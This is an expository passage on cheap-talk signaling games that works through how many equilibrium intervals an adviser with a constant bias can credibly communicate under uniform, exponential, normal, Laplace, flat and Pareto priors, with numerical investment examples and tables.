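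Under this condition, no two equilibria have the same number of intervals. If two equilibria both had N, the one with the higher first boundary would also have the higher N-th boundary, but the N-th boundary is 1 in both. Crawford and Sobel also prove that both players' expected payoffs rise with the number of intervals. Sobel (2007) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the condition also implies that a larger bias never raises the maximum number of intervals and can lower it, and that for a fixed number of intervals a larger bias makes both players worse off. The uniform formulas show each of these effects.

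These rankings apply before the sender learns x. In a particular state, more intervals can be worse. If the right investment is 0.20, the investor chooses exactly 0.20 in the equilibrium with two intervals and 0.30 in the one with three. The equilibrium with three intervals has boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467 instead of 0.40, so it does not simply split one of the two intervals. Chen and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call the equilibrium with the most intervals the "most informative" one, although economists usually do.

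For quadratic losses and a constant bias, condition (M) holds under any log-concave prior. This follows from a property that Szalay uses, that if both ends of an interval move up by the same amount, the average state in it moves up by no more than that. Suppose the first boundary, t₁, rises by some amount δ. The average of the states below it, y₁, rises by at most δ, so the next action, 2(t₁ + b) − y₁, rises by at least 2δ − δ = δ. That action is the average of the states between the first and second boundaries, which would rise by less than δ if the second boundary did. The second boundary therefore rises by at least δ, and by the same argument each later boundary rises by at least as much as the one before. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that more intervals also mean lower expected losses for both players under every log-concave prior, whether or not the states are bounded.

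### Two equilibria with the same number of intervals

If the prior is not log-concave, condition (M) can fail. In *Non-Uniqueness of Equilibria in One-Shot Games of Strategic Communication*, Valsecchi (2009) shows how to build priors under which different equilibria have the same number of intervals. The method starts from two priors, one tilted towards lower states, whose two-interval equilibria have different boundaries. Valsecchi then builds a new prior under which each boundary gives an equilibrium. This works because, for a receiver with quadratic losses, only the average state on each side of a boundary matters, and suitable amounts of probability below, between and above the two boundaries can match the averages for both.

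In the investment example with b = 0.05, suppose the investor thinks the right amount is below 0.30 with probability 1/8, between 0.30 and 0.50 with probability 1/2, and above 0.50 with probability 3/8. Within each range, all values are equally likely. If the adviser switches from "small" to "large" at 0.30, the investor answers with 0.15 or 0.55. The midpoint is 0.35, which is the ideal of an adviser who has seen 0.30. If he switches at 0.50 instead, she answers with 0.35 or 0.75, and the midpoint is 0.55, the ideal of an adviser who has seen 0.50. Both are equilibria with two intervals. Condition (M) fails here because the sequences with first boundaries 0.30 and 0.50 have the same second boundary, 1.

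The jumps in this example's density are not essential, because any density with the same probabilities and averages in the three ranges has the same two equilibria.

The prior variance is 0.0542. The investor's loss is 0.0367 if the adviser switches at 0.30 and 0.0167 if he switches at 0.50. The loss is higher at 0.30 because "small" then rules out a great deal but is rarely true, while "large" covers seven-eighths of the probability and hardly changes her beliefs. The number of intervals therefore does not determine the value of advice unless the prior satisfies a condition such as (M) or log-concavity. Without such a condition, the upper bound N* on the number of intervals does not determine the number of equilibria either.

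### Stretching the range

Now keep the bias at 0.05 and let the state be uniform between 0 and L. The investor still faces an adviser who wants $50,000 too much, but the project may be as large as $10 million or $100 million. Indifference at a boundary does not involve L, so each interval is still 0.2 wider than the one below. Only the total width changes:

N·w₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = L.

The lowest interval has positive width if 2N(N − 1)b < L, which becomes N(N − 1) < 10L when b = 0.05. For L = 1, the largest N that satisfies this is 3, because 3 × 2 = 6 is below 10 and 4 × 3 = 12 is not. For L = 10, the limit is 100 and the largest N is 10 (10 × 9 = 90, 11 × 10 = 110). For L = 100, the limit is 1,000 and the largest N is 32 (32 × 31 = 992, 33 × 32 = 1,056).

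An interval of width w now has probability w/L, so the loss is the sum of the w³ divided by 12L. The average width is L/N, and the deviations from it are the same as before, which gives

receiver's loss = L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

Suppose the state is uniform on [0, L], losses are quadratic, and the sender's bias is b = 0.05. In an equilibrium with N intervals, the receiver's expected loss is the sum of two terms, L²/(12N²) and b²(N² − 1)/3. For L = 10, at most 10 intervals fit, and the two terms are then 0.0833 and 0.0825. For L = 100, at most 32 fit, and the terms are 0.814 and 0.853. The minimum gap of 2b between the receiver's actions would by itself allow up to 1 + L/(2b) intervals. Under babbling, the receiver's expected loss is the prior variance, L²/12.

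| L | Most intervals | Limit from the minimum gap | Receiver's loss | Prior variance | Share of variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 0.016 | 0.083 | 19% |
| 10 | 10 | 101 | 0.166 | 8.33 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 32 | 1,001 | 1.67 | 833 | 0.2% |

Since N(N − 1) can be at most about L/(2b), the maximum N is close to √(L/(2b)). It grows with the square root of L, so a range a hundred times as long fits only about ten times as many intervals. The upper bound from the minimum gap grows in proportion to L, so it exceeds the actual maximum by a larger and larger factor as the range lengthens.

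Substituting N² = L/(2b) into the loss formula makes each of its two terms about bL/6, so the loss is roughly bL/3. The loss therefore grows without limit as L increases, even though the conflict of interest stays the same. The investor's typical error, the square root of her loss, rises from about $126,000 when L = 1 to $1.29 million when L = 100. Relative to her initial uncertainty, however, the advice becomes almost perfect, because a bias of $50,000 hardly matters to someone who initially knows only that the figure is between zero and $100 million. Dividing the loss by the prior variance, L²/12, shows that the share of variance left after the advice is about 4b/L, which shrinks towards zero as L increases.

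The extra error comes from the top of the range. The i-th boundary is at roughly 2b·i² and the interval there is about 4b·i wide, so intervals near a state x are about √(8bx) wide. With L = 100, the adviser can place a project of about $1 million within a range about $600,000 wide, but a project of about $90 million only within a range about $6 million wide. The variance within an interval near x is about 8bx/12, and its average over all states from 0 to L is again bL/3. If every interval had a width of 0.1, the same as the minimum gap, the loss would be 0.0008 for any L, but this partition is not an equilibrium because widths have to increase.

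Stretching a uniform prior raises the upper bound on the state and spreads the probability more thinly, so that very large projects become as likely as small ones. The growing loss therefore does not come from the higher bound alone. A prior could extend just as far and still put most of its probability on small states.

However high the ceiling is, it also affects messages about the smallest projects. With L = 100 and 32 intervals, the lowest interval is 100/32 − 3.1 = 0.025 wide, or $25,000. If the ceiling rises to $105.6 million, the maximum is still 32 intervals, but the lowest is $200,000 wide and every other interval is also $175,000 wider. If the ceiling rises slightly further, a 33rd interval appears at the bottom, with almost no width. As L keeps growing, the width of the lowest interval in the equilibrium with the most intervals repeatedly rises from 0 to 4b and drops back to 0.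 These equilibria therefore do not converge, and there is no game with a uniform prior on a half-line for them to converge to.

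## States without an upper limit: the direction of the bias decides

A uniform prior cannot cover a half-line, so a prior over states without an upper limit must give very high states little probability. Suppose the right investment can be any amount from zero upwards, with larger amounts less likely than smaller ones. The adviser may want the investor to put in $100,000 more than is best for her, or $100,000 less. Under a uniform prior on [0, 1], these two conflicts are symmetric, so the adviser can credibly distinguish the same number of intervals in both. But if the right investment is exponentially distributed with a mean of $1 million, an adviser who wants too much can distinguish at most four intervals, while one who wants too little can distinguish infinitely many.

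### The theorems for log-concave priors

Kazıklı and colleagues assume quadratic losses, a constant bias and a log-concave prior on a half-line. Let the lowest state be 0 and the prior mean μ. (If the lowest state is some other number, μ stands for the distance from it to the mean.)

With an upward bias, an equilibrium can have only finitely many intervals. There is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals from 1 up to some maximum. If 2b is at least μ, that maximum is 1 and the only equilibrium is babbling.

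If the bias is downward, there is exactly one equilibrium for each finite number of intervals, and at least one with infinitely many.

Reversing the number line gives the corresponding results for states that have an upper limit but no lower one.

| States | Upward bias | Downward bias |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | Finitely many intervals | Any number, or infinitely many |
| No lower limit | Any number, or infinitely many | Finitely many intervals |

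The number of intervals is finite when the sender's bias is towards the unbounded end of the state space, and unlimited when it is towards the bounded end.

Corollary 1 of the paper omits the condition on the direction of the bias. As worded, it covers every log-concave prior on a half-line that is unbounded above, but Theorems 5 and 10 of the same paper rule out equilibria with infinitely many intervals when the bias is upward.

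The first version of this work was a conference paper, *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (Sarıtaş, Furrer and colleagues, 2019). It solved the game with an exponential prior for both directions of bias, and most of the exact results below for that prior come from it.

### Mean excess

Suppose the investor learns only that x is above some threshold t. The mean excess at t is the distance from t to the average of the states above it:

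e(t) = E[x | x > t] − t.

Under an exponential prior, the mean excess is the same at every threshold. If the prior mean is $1 million, projects above $3 million average $4 million, and projects above $10 million average $11 million.

For some other priors, the mean excess falls as t rises. If the prior is the upper half of a standard normal density, doubled so that it integrates to 1, the mean excess falls from 0.80 at t = 0 to 0.28 at t = 3, and continues towards zero. If x is instead the sum of two independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, the mean excess is (2 + t)/(1 + t), which falls from 2 at t = 0 towards 1 but never drops below 1.

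Under a log-concave prior the mean excess never rises with t. This is the property that Szalay uses, applied to an interval with no upper end: if the lower end moves up, the average moves up by no more than that. The mean excess is therefore never greater than its value at the lowest state, which is μ. (Under a thick-tailed prior such as the Pareto it can grow without limit.)

The mean excess limits how far an action can lie above the bottom of its interval. Extending an interval upwards raises its average, but an interval containing every state above t still averages only t + e(t). Under an exponential prior with mean 1, for example, no interval that starts at 2 can lead to an investment above 3, because very large states are too unlikely to raise the average much. Under a uniform prior, each extra $100,000 of width raises the average by $50,000 until the interval reaches the ceiling.

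### Why an upward bias runs out of intervals

Indifference at a boundary requires the distance up to the next action to be 2b greater than the distance down to the previous one.

Let dᵢ be the distance from the bottom of the i-th interval to its action, and suppose that the density falls throughout the state space. Lower states in an interval are then likelier than higher ones, so the action lies below the midpoint, and the distance from the action to the top of the interval is greater than dᵢ. Together with indifference, this gives

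dᵢ₊₁ > dᵢ + 2b.

Each action must lie further above the bottom of its interval than the action before did, by more than 2b. Since d₁ is positive, the N-th distance is greater than 2(N − 1)b. But it cannot exceed the mean excess, which is at most μ. So 2(N − 1)b < μ, or

N < 1 + μ/(2b).

An exponential prior with rate λ has density λe^(−λx) and mean 1/λ, so the limit becomes N < 1 + 1/(2bλ). Kazıklı and colleagues state it as the whole part of 1 + 1/(2bλ), but because the inequality is strict, the true limit is one lower than theirs whenever 1/(2bλ) is a whole number.

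The proof also excludes an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, since its intervals, counted from the bottom, would have to satisfy the same inequality for every N. The proof does not use an upper limit on the states. In Crawford and Sobel's game the number of intervals is finite because the actions must be a minimum distance apart and the range is bounded. Here the range is unbounded, but the number is still finite because the distances dᵢ have to keep growing and the prior's decreasing density keeps them from exceeding μ.

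The same comparison implies that babbling is the only equilibrium when 2b is at least μ. The action for states just above a boundary t must exceed t by more than 2b, but it can exceed t by at most e(t), which is at most μ. No boundary can therefore exist. This argument does not require a falling density.

If 2b is less than μ, an equilibrium with two intervals exists. The trial-boundary argument for bounded states still works, with a very large t replacing the upper endpoint. At that t, the lower action is at most μ and the upper action is at most t + μ, so their midpoint is at most t/2 + μ, well below the sender's ideal of t + b.

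Many log-concave densities rise before they fall. The density of the sum of two exponential amounts, xe^(−x), rises until x = 1. Below that peak an action may lie above the midpoint of its interval, so the distances dᵢ need not grow by 2b at every step. The number of actions in that stretch is still finite, because it is a bounded range and any two actions are at least 2b apart. Kazıklı and colleagues combine the two arguments. If the density is continuous and falls beyond some point K, and the mean excess beyond K is at most η, then N is at most the whole part of

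(K + η)/(2b) + 3.

For the sum of two exponential amounts, K = 1 and η = 1.5, so with b = 0.1 there can be at most 15 intervals. The bound holds whenever the mean is finite and the upper tail is well behaved, even if the density is not log-concave everywhere.

The paper proves the log-concave theorem differently, and its proof does not cover every case. It relies on the mean excess e(t) falling to zero as t grows. No boundary can lie above the point where e(t) drops below 2b, and only finitely many fit below it. This works for the half-normal prior. With b = 0.1, its mean excess drops to 0.2 at about t = 4.6, so every boundary is below that point. But the mean excess of an exponential prior is 1/λ for every t, and for the sum of two exponential amounts it never falls below 1. The theorem is still correct, because the argument from growing distances covers these priors too. That argument can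 also give a much tighter limit. For the half-normal prior with b = 0.1, N must be less than 1 + 0.798/0.2 = 4.99, so at most four intervals are possible.

### The exponential prior with an upward bias

Let the right investment have an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million, so that λ = 1. (For any other rate, measuring amounts in units of the mean turns the bias into bλ and leaves everything else unchanged.) An interval of width w that starts at t has the average t + 1 − h(w), where

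h(w) = w/(e^w − 1).

The function h falls from 1 for a very narrow interval to 0 for an infinitely wide one. The action is therefore 1 − h(w) above the bottom of the interval and w − 1 + h(w) below the top. Substituting these distances into the indifference condition gives

wᵢ + h(wᵢ) = 2 − 2b − h(wᵢ₊₁).

The top interval has no upper end, so its h is zero. We can therefore find the widths one by one from the top down.

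With b = 0.1, the right-hand side at the first step is 1.8. The highest finite interval must therefore satisfy w + h(w) = 1.8, which gives w = 1.318 and h(w) = 0.482. For the interval below it, w + h(w) must be 1.8 − 0.482 = 1.318, so w = 0.581 and h(w) = 0.738. For the next one down, w + h(w) must be 1.062, so w = 0.122 and h(w) = 0.940. For a further interval, w + h(w) would have to be 0.860, but it is at least 1 for every width. The recursion therefore stops with three finite intervals and the unbounded one above them.

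| The adviser reports that x is | Probability | The investor invests | Contribution to her loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.06 | 0.0001 |
| between 0.12 and 0.70 | 0.390 | 0.38 | 0.011 |
| between 0.70 and 2.02 | 0.363 | 1.22 | 0.048 |
| above 2.02 | 0.132 | 3.02 | 0.132 |

An adviser who has seen 2.02 would like an investment of 2.12, which is halfway between 1.22 and 3.02.

The investor's expected loss is about 0.19, compared with 1 under babbling. More than two-thirds of it comes from the top interval, although x falls there less than one time in seven. When the investor hears that x is above 2.02, she invests $3.02 million, whether the right figure is $3 million or $10 million. She is as uncertain about the amount above 2.02 as she was about the whole amount at the start, so the variance is again 1.

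In this case, 1 + 1/(2bλ) equals 6. The number of intervals must be strictly below this, so the general bound allows five, but only four fit. The bound is loose because it includes only the increase of 2b at each boundary and omits the further increase inside every interval, where the falling density puts the action below the midpoint.

The recursion also shows how small the bias must be for a given number of intervals. Two intervals require a positive solution of w + h(w) = 2 − 2b, which exists only if the right-hand side is above 1, so b must be below 0.5. This agrees with the general condition that 2b be less than μ. For three intervals, a second finite width must exist. It has to satisfy w + h(w) = w′, where w′ is the width of the interval above, so w′ must be greater than 1. Sarıtaş and colleagues show that this happens exactly when

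b < (e − 2)/(2(e − 1)) ≈ 0.209,

where e is the base of natural logarithms. Solving the recursion numerically gives the thresholds for four and five.

| Intervals | The bias must be below | Threshold implied by the general bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.209 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.125 |

The general bound is exact for two intervals and becomes looser after that. At b = 0.01 it allows 50 intervals, but the recursion stops at 13.

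Because the widths do not depend on where the recursion ends, the equilibria fit inside one another in an unusual way. The equilibrium with two intervals has a boundary at 1.318. The one with three has boundaries at 0.581 and 1.899, which are 1.318 apart. Adding an interval inserts a new one at the bottom and pushes all the others up without changing their widths. Once the investor hears that x is not in the new interval, she faces the old game again, with the boundary as its new zero. If the new interval has width w and J is her loss in the old equilibrium, her loss in the new one is

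(1 − e^(−w))·V(w) + e^(−w)·J,

where V(w) = 1 − w²/(e^w + e^(−w) − 2) is the variance of x within the new interval. The new interval is narrower than all the others, so V(w) is below J and the extra interval reduces the loss.

### The exponential prior with a downward bias

Now let the adviser want $100,000 less than is best for the investor, perhaps because he would like to keep some of the money for another project. With b = −0.1, the recursion becomes

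wᵢ + h(wᵢ) = 2.2 − h(wᵢ₊₁).

Since h is never above 1, the right-hand side is always at least 1.2, so a positive width always exists and the recursion never stops. From the top down, the finite widths are 1.856, 1.397, 1.234, 1.165 and 1.134, and they approach 1.107. The first N − 1 of these widths give the equilibrium with N intervals.

In the equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, every interval has the same width w, about 1.107, which solves w + 2h(w) = 2.2. The investor's action is 0.453 above the bottom of each interval and 0.653 below the top. An adviser at the lowest boundary, 1.107, would like an investment of 1.007, which is halfway between the investor's actions of 0.453 and 1.560. The investor's expected loss is the variance within an interval, which is about 0.096 for every interval. A project of $10 million now leads to an investment within about $700,000 of the right figure.

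Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium with infinitely many intervals under an exponential prior. With any other first width, the later widths move away from 1.107. If the first interval is 1.0 wide, the next four must be 0.90, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.06 wide, and the action for the interval after those would have to lie below that interval's lower boundary. If the first is 1.2 wide, the next three must be 1.31, 1.61 and 2.74 wide, and the next action would have to be 1.73 above the last boundary. No interval can produce that action, because the mean state in an interval is at most 1 above its lower boundary. For each finite number of intervals from two upwards, one particular first width above 1.107 puts the final action exactly 1 above the last boundary, which gives the equilibrium with that number of intervals.

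The two directions compare as follows.

| Intervals | Investor's loss, b = 0.1 | Investor's loss, b = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.201 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.142 |
| 5 | no such equilibrium | 0.117 |
| Infinitely many | no such equilibrium | 0.096 |

With two intervals, the direction of the bias hardly affects the loss. The best losses, 0.192 and 0.096, differ mostly because the downward bias allows more intervals.

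A small bias makes the mechanism easier to see, because most intervals are then narrow. Under an exponential prior with mean 1, the average of a narrow interval lies about w²/12 below its midpoint. Indifference then requires

wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ ≈ 4b + w²/3.

The term 4b also appears under a uniform prior, and w²/3 comes from the decreasing density. With an upward bias both terms are positive, so the intervals widen faster and faster, and after about 1.36/√b of them the next one would have to be infinitely wide. With a downward bias the terms have opposite signs and cancel when w = √(12|b|). For b = −0.1 this gives w = 1.095, close to the exact value of 1.107.

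The approximation also gives the investor's loss, which is the variance within an interval, w²/12, averaged over the prior. With a downward bias, this variance is about |b| in every interval, so the loss is also about |b|. With an upward bias, the intervals near a state x satisfy w² ≈ 12b(e^(2x/3) − 1), and the loss is about 2b. When the conflict is small, an upward bias therefore causes about twice the loss of a downward bias of the same size.

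### Other priors with a downward bias

For other log-concave priors the widths follow no simple recursion, but the equilibria can again be found from the top. Choose a highest boundary T. The investor's action above it is T + e(T). The adviser at T would like T − |b|, so he is indifferent only if the action below is

T − e(T) − 2|b|.

The required action is always below T, but it must also be the average of an interval that ends at T. When T is low, no such interval exists, because even the average of all the states from 0 to T is too high. As T rises, the required action rises by at least as much, since the mean excess does not increase. The average of the states from 0 to T never exceeds μ, so the required action eventually equals it. The interval below T then starts exactly at 0, which gives the equilibrium with two intervals.

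If T rises further, a second boundary appears above 0, and the same reasoning applies to the interval below it. Log-concavity makes each lower boundary rise at least as fast as T, so each one passes through 0 only once. Because T also has no upper limit, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals.

With an upward bias, the same construction soon fails. The action below T would have to be T − e(T) + 2b, which is below T only if the mean excess e(T) is greater than 2b. The condition for each further step down is harder to satisfy.

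Kazıklı and colleagues use Tychonoff's fixed-point theorem to show that an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals exists. They first prove that, with a downward bias, every interval in such an equilibrium has a width between 2|b| and some fixed upper limit. They then consider all infinite lists of boundaries that satisfy these limits. For each list, the receiver responds with the average state in each interval, and the sender responds with new boundaries. This operation is continuous and keeps the list within the limits, so by the theorem some list maps to itself, and that list is an equilibrium. The proof does not show how many such equilibria there are or how to compute one. It also covers priors that are not log-concave if their tails satisfy the conditions above.

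### What a ceiling would change

An exponential prior is lopsided as well as unbounded, and a lopsided prior alone would make the direction of the bias matter. We can separate the two effects by cutting the exponential prior off at a ceiling L and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add to 1. The recursion is the same as before, except that the top interval now has a finite width.

With b = 0.1, there are at most four intervals, however high the ceiling. A ceiling makes the top interval finite, which narrows every interval below it, so the recursion cannot continue for longer than it would without a ceiling. With b = −0.1, 11 intervals fit when L = 10 and 92 fit when L = 100, and raising the ceiling by another $1.1 million allows about one more.

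Only the ceiling keeps the number of intervals finite when the bias is downward, whereas a high ceiling makes no difference when the bias is upward, because the conflict of interest and the thinning prior already limit the number. Both patterns differ from that of the uniform prior, where the number of intervals grows with the square root of L for either direction of bias.

### Reaching an equilibrium by adjustment

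The direction of the bias also matters if the players reach an equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose the adviser starts with arbitrary boundaries, the investor responds with the average state in each interval, the adviser moves his boundaries to suit her actions, and they repeat these steps. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that with a downward bias and a strictly log-concave prior on [0, ∞), this process always leads to the equilibrium with the number of intervals they started with.

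With an upward bias, the adviser may stop using some messages during the process. For example, with the exponential prior, b = 0.1 and starting boundaries at 0.05 and 0.10, the investor answers the two lower messages with about 0.025 and 0.075. The adviser would be indifferent between these answers at 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, which is below the lowest state, so he prefers 0.075 in every state and never sends the lowest message again. The process may then end with fewer intervals than it started with, even if an equilibrium with the original number exists. It still ends with at least two if the bias is small enough to allow them.

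### Later work on unbounded states

In *Cheap talk with extreme states*, Ambrus and Zhao (2023) find that when the state space is unbounded, a prior with thin tails places no upper limit on the number of intervals. This cannot be true of every half-line, because the exponential prior has a thin tail but allows only four intervals with an upward bias of b = 0.1. The number can be unlimited only if the state space is unbounded in the direction opposite to the bias. The whole real line always meets this condition because it is unbounded in both directions.

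## States without limits in either direction, and the thickness of the tails

If the investor may buy an asset or sell it short, the right position can be any number, positive or negative. For quadratic losses, a constant bias and a log-concave prior on the whole line, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium with each finite number of intervals, whatever the size or direction of the bias. They also prove that equilibria with infinitely many intervals exist. Some communication is therefore possible even when the bias is very large, but it may concern states so unlikely that the advice is almost worthless.

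### Why another interval always fits

The construction that worked on the half-line with a downward bias also works here, in mirror image, with an upward bias. It starts with a lowest boundary T and moves it down. As T falls, log-concavity makes the action that keeps type T indifferent fall at least as fast, but the average of all states above T never falls below the prior mean. Once T is low enough, the required action is below that average, and a second boundary appears from the far right. Lowering T further adds a third, and so on without end. On a half-line with a lowest state, T cannot go below that state, so an upward bias allowed only finitely many intervals there.

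The existence proof for infinitely many intervals uses the same fixed-point theorem as on the half-line, but there is no lowest state from which to count the boundaries. With an upward bias, Kazıklı and colleagues instead count down from the highest boundary, after showing that it must lie within fixed limits. The proof needs a continuous density, a finite mean and two conditions on each tail: the density must decrease outward, and the mean excess must stay below some fixed number. The middle of the distribution can have any shape. For example, an even mixture of two normal distributions with distant means has two peaks and is not log-concave, but it meets these conditions and so has an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals. The uniqueness theorem does not cover this mixture.

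### The normal prior

Sarıtaş and colleagues had already proved that equilibria with infinitely many intervals exist under a normal prior at any bias. Suppose the prior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bias b is upward. The density falls above μ, so the half-line argument for an upward bias applies there. Kazıklı and colleagues conclude that at most σ/(2b) intervals lie above the mean. The mean excess at μ is 0.80σ, so the same argument gives a slightly tighter upper limit of 0.40σ/b.

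All the other intervals lie lower down, where there is no such limit. An equilibrium with infinitely many intervals has a highest one, which is unbounded above, but no lowest one. Far down the lower tail, the lengths of the intervals approach 2b. The normal density rises so steeply there that almost all the probability in an interval lies close to its top, and so does the receiver's action. A sender whose type t is at the boundary between two intervals is therefore only slightly above the lower action, and he is indifferent only if the upper action is about 2b above t. That action is also close to the top of its interval, so the interval is about 2b long. The minimum gap between actions is almost exactly the actual gap here, whereas it was far too low an estimate under a uniform prior.

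A numerical solution with σ = 1 and b = 0.1 shows both patterns. The highest boundary is at about 0.28, so only one interval lies wholly above the mean, although σ/(2b) would allow five. The first four intervals below that boundary are about 1.05, 0.83, 0.71 and 0.65 wide, and the widths continue to shrink slowly towards 0.2.

Other priors have different limits. The Laplace density falls exponentially on both sides of its peak, so in its lower tail an upward bias creates the same problem as a downward bias under an exponential prior. If the density falls by a factor of e per unit and b = 0.1, then in an equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, every interval wholly below the peak must be 1.107 wide.

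### When the adviser wants far too much

Suppose the right position in the asset is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million, and the adviser always wants the investor to hold $1 million more than is best for her. If the investor's prior were uniform with the same variance, the states would span √12 ≈ 3.46 million dollars. Babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is at least a quarter of that length, or about $0.87 million. The adviser's bias exceeds this, so the adviser could tell her nothing.

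Under the normal prior there is an equilibrium with two intervals. Its boundary t must satisfy

t + 1 = ½ (E[x | x < t] + E[x | x > t]),

and the solution is t ≈ −2.31. The adviser says "low" when x is below −2.31, and the investor then sells $2.65 million short. Otherwise she buys about $28,000 worth. An adviser who has seen −2.31 would like a position of −1.31, which is halfway between the two.

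The sender is willing to say "low" because the investor's usual action is too high even for him. If x is −3, his ideal action is −2, which is 0.65 from the investor's action after "low" but more than 2 from her usual action. With a large bias, the boundary is always a little below −2b. The investor's usual action is then close to zero, and the sender's ideal, x + b, is closer to x than to zero only in states below −2b.

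The adviser says "low" only about 1% of the time, and the investor's expected loss falls from 1 under babbling to 0.926. The infinitely many intervals after the second together reduce her loss by less than 0.0001, because x is so rarely in them. The next boundaries down are at about −4.84, −7.17 and −9.41, and the probability that x is below −4.84 is less than one in a million.

The following direct calculations use a standard normal prior.

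| Bias | Boundary with two intervals | Probability of "low" | Loss with two intervals | Loss with infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.27 | 39% | 0.381 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | −1.28 | 10% | 0.657 | 0.645 |
| 1 | −2.31 | 1% | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| 2 | −4.22 | 0.001% | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The number of intervals is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the advice when the states are unbounded. Ambrus and Zhao make the same point about thin-tailed priors in general, noting that the size of the bias still determines how coarse the messages are in the central part of the distribution, where most of the probability lies.

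### Thicker tails with the same variance

The uniform, normal and Laplace densities are all log-concave, but the normal puts more probability on extreme states than the uniform, and the Laplace puts more than the normal. The next table gives the investor's loss in the equilibrium with the most intervals, when each prior has a variance of 1. The uniform losses come from the formula for bounded states, and the others are direct calculations for infinitely many intervals.

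| Bias | Uniform | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.165 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.926 | 0.863 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.981 |

When the bias is small, thicker tails make the advice worse. With an upward bias, the intervals widen towards the top of the distribution, and a thick upper tail puts more extreme states into the last, unbounded interval. As the bias approaches zero, the approximation for narrow intervals gives the three losses as about 1.15b, 1.77b and 2.12b.

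When the bias is large, the order reverses. The adviser can then report only that the state is extremely low, and that report is more valuable when extreme states are more likely and further out. With b = 1, the adviser says "low" about as often under the Laplace prior as under the normal one, but the investor responds with a larger short position under the Laplace prior, which reduces her loss more.

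This reversal depends on the constant bias. Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, analyse a game in which the receiver bears a cost of adapting her action to the state, so the players' disagreement grows without limit as the adjustment gets larger. They find that stretching the distribution lowers the payoffs from communication and from delegation, in which the sender chooses the action himself, but does not change which of the two is better. In an earlier version, Deimen and Szalay (2023) also report that convex transformations of the state, which change the shape of its distribution and not just its scale, reduce the payoff from communication. With a constant bias, by contrast, doubling σ has the same effect on the partition as halving b, so the adviser can remove a larger share of the investor's uncertainty, although the remaining loss is larger in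 absolute terms.

### A flat prior

The range of states alone does not determine which direction of bias allows infinitely many intervals. A flat prior, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length, shows this. Its total weight is infinite, so it is not a true probability distribution (it is "improper"). But the average state in any bounded interval is still the midpoint, so each interval must again be 4b wider than the one below.

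On the half-line from 0 upwards, an upward bias allows infinitely many intervals to satisfy this condition. With b = 0.05, the widths could be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and so on, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. Any other positive width for the first interval also works, so there is a continuum of such partitions.

With b = −0.05, each interval must be 0.2 narrower than the one below. If the first is 1.0 wide, the next four are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 wide, and a sixth would have zero width, so the intervals cover the states only up to 3. A wider first interval extends this range, but the range is still finite. The remaining states cannot form one last interval either, because under a flat prior an unbounded interval has no average.

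No partition covers the whole line. With an upward bias, the intervals shrink to zero width as the state decreases, and with a downward bias, they do so as it increases.

Under the exponential prior, the results for the same half-line were the other way round. The difference comes from the slope of the density. If f is the density and f′ its derivative, the average of a narrow interval of width w lies about w²f′/(12f) above its midpoint, so neighbouring widths satisfy

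wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ ≈ 4b − w²f′/(3f).

Under a flat prior, f′ is zero, so nothing offsets the term 4b. Under an exponential prior, f′ is negative, so the term in f′ can offset a downward bias but reinforces an upward one.

The same comparison explains why a very wide normal prior, which is almost flat near its mean, still has equilibria that cover the whole line. With an upward bias, the intervals narrow toward lower states, as they would under a flat prior. But f′/f equals the distance below the mean divided by σ², so it keeps growing as the state falls, and eventually the second term offsets 4b and keeps the widths from reaching zero.

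### A Pareto prior

A proper prior with a thick enough tail can also break the pattern. Let x have a Pareto distribution on [1, ∞) with exponent 2.1, so the probability of a state above t is t^(−2.1). The mean is 2.1/1.1 ≈ 1.909, which is 0.909 above the lowest state. Under a log-concave prior with the same mean and lowest state, babbling would be the only equilibrium for any upward bias of at least half that distance, or 0.455.

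If two intervals meet at 3, the average state is 1.487 below the boundary and 5.727 above it. The midpoint of these averages is 3.607, so type 3 is indifferent between the two intervals if b ≈ 0.607. The intervals therefore form an equilibrium at a bias a third larger than the log-concave limit.

The assumption that fails is that the mean excess never rises. Under this prior it is

e(t) = t/1.1,

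which grows in proportion to the threshold. For a boundary at t, the action above it must exceed t by more than 2b, which is 1.214 here. At the lowest state the mean excess is only 0.909, but at 3 it is 2.727. An investor who learns that a loss or a fortune is large under such a prior should expect it to be very much larger than the threshold, and this leaves room for the high action that an upward-biased adviser requires.

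The two-interval equilibrium is also not unique. At the same bias of 0.607, one such equilibrium has its boundary at 3 and another at about 4.09. The receiver's loss is 15.7 in the first and 15.5 in the second, compared with 17.4 under babbling. As the boundary t rises from 1, the bias that makes type t indifferent rises from 0.455 to about 0.610 and then falls, so every bias strictly between those two values gives two such equilibria. Under a log-concave prior, the corresponding bias only falls as the boundary rises, so each bias gives at most one two-interval equilibrium.

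The exponent in this example is just above 2 because a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or less has infinite variance. If the exponent is above 1 but no higher than 2, the mean is finite, but the receiver's expected loss is infinite whatever she does, as it was under the Cauchy prior, even after she learns that the state is above some threshold. She could still choose the conditional mean, but minimising expected loss would give her no reason to prefer it to any other action.

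### What is known about thick tails

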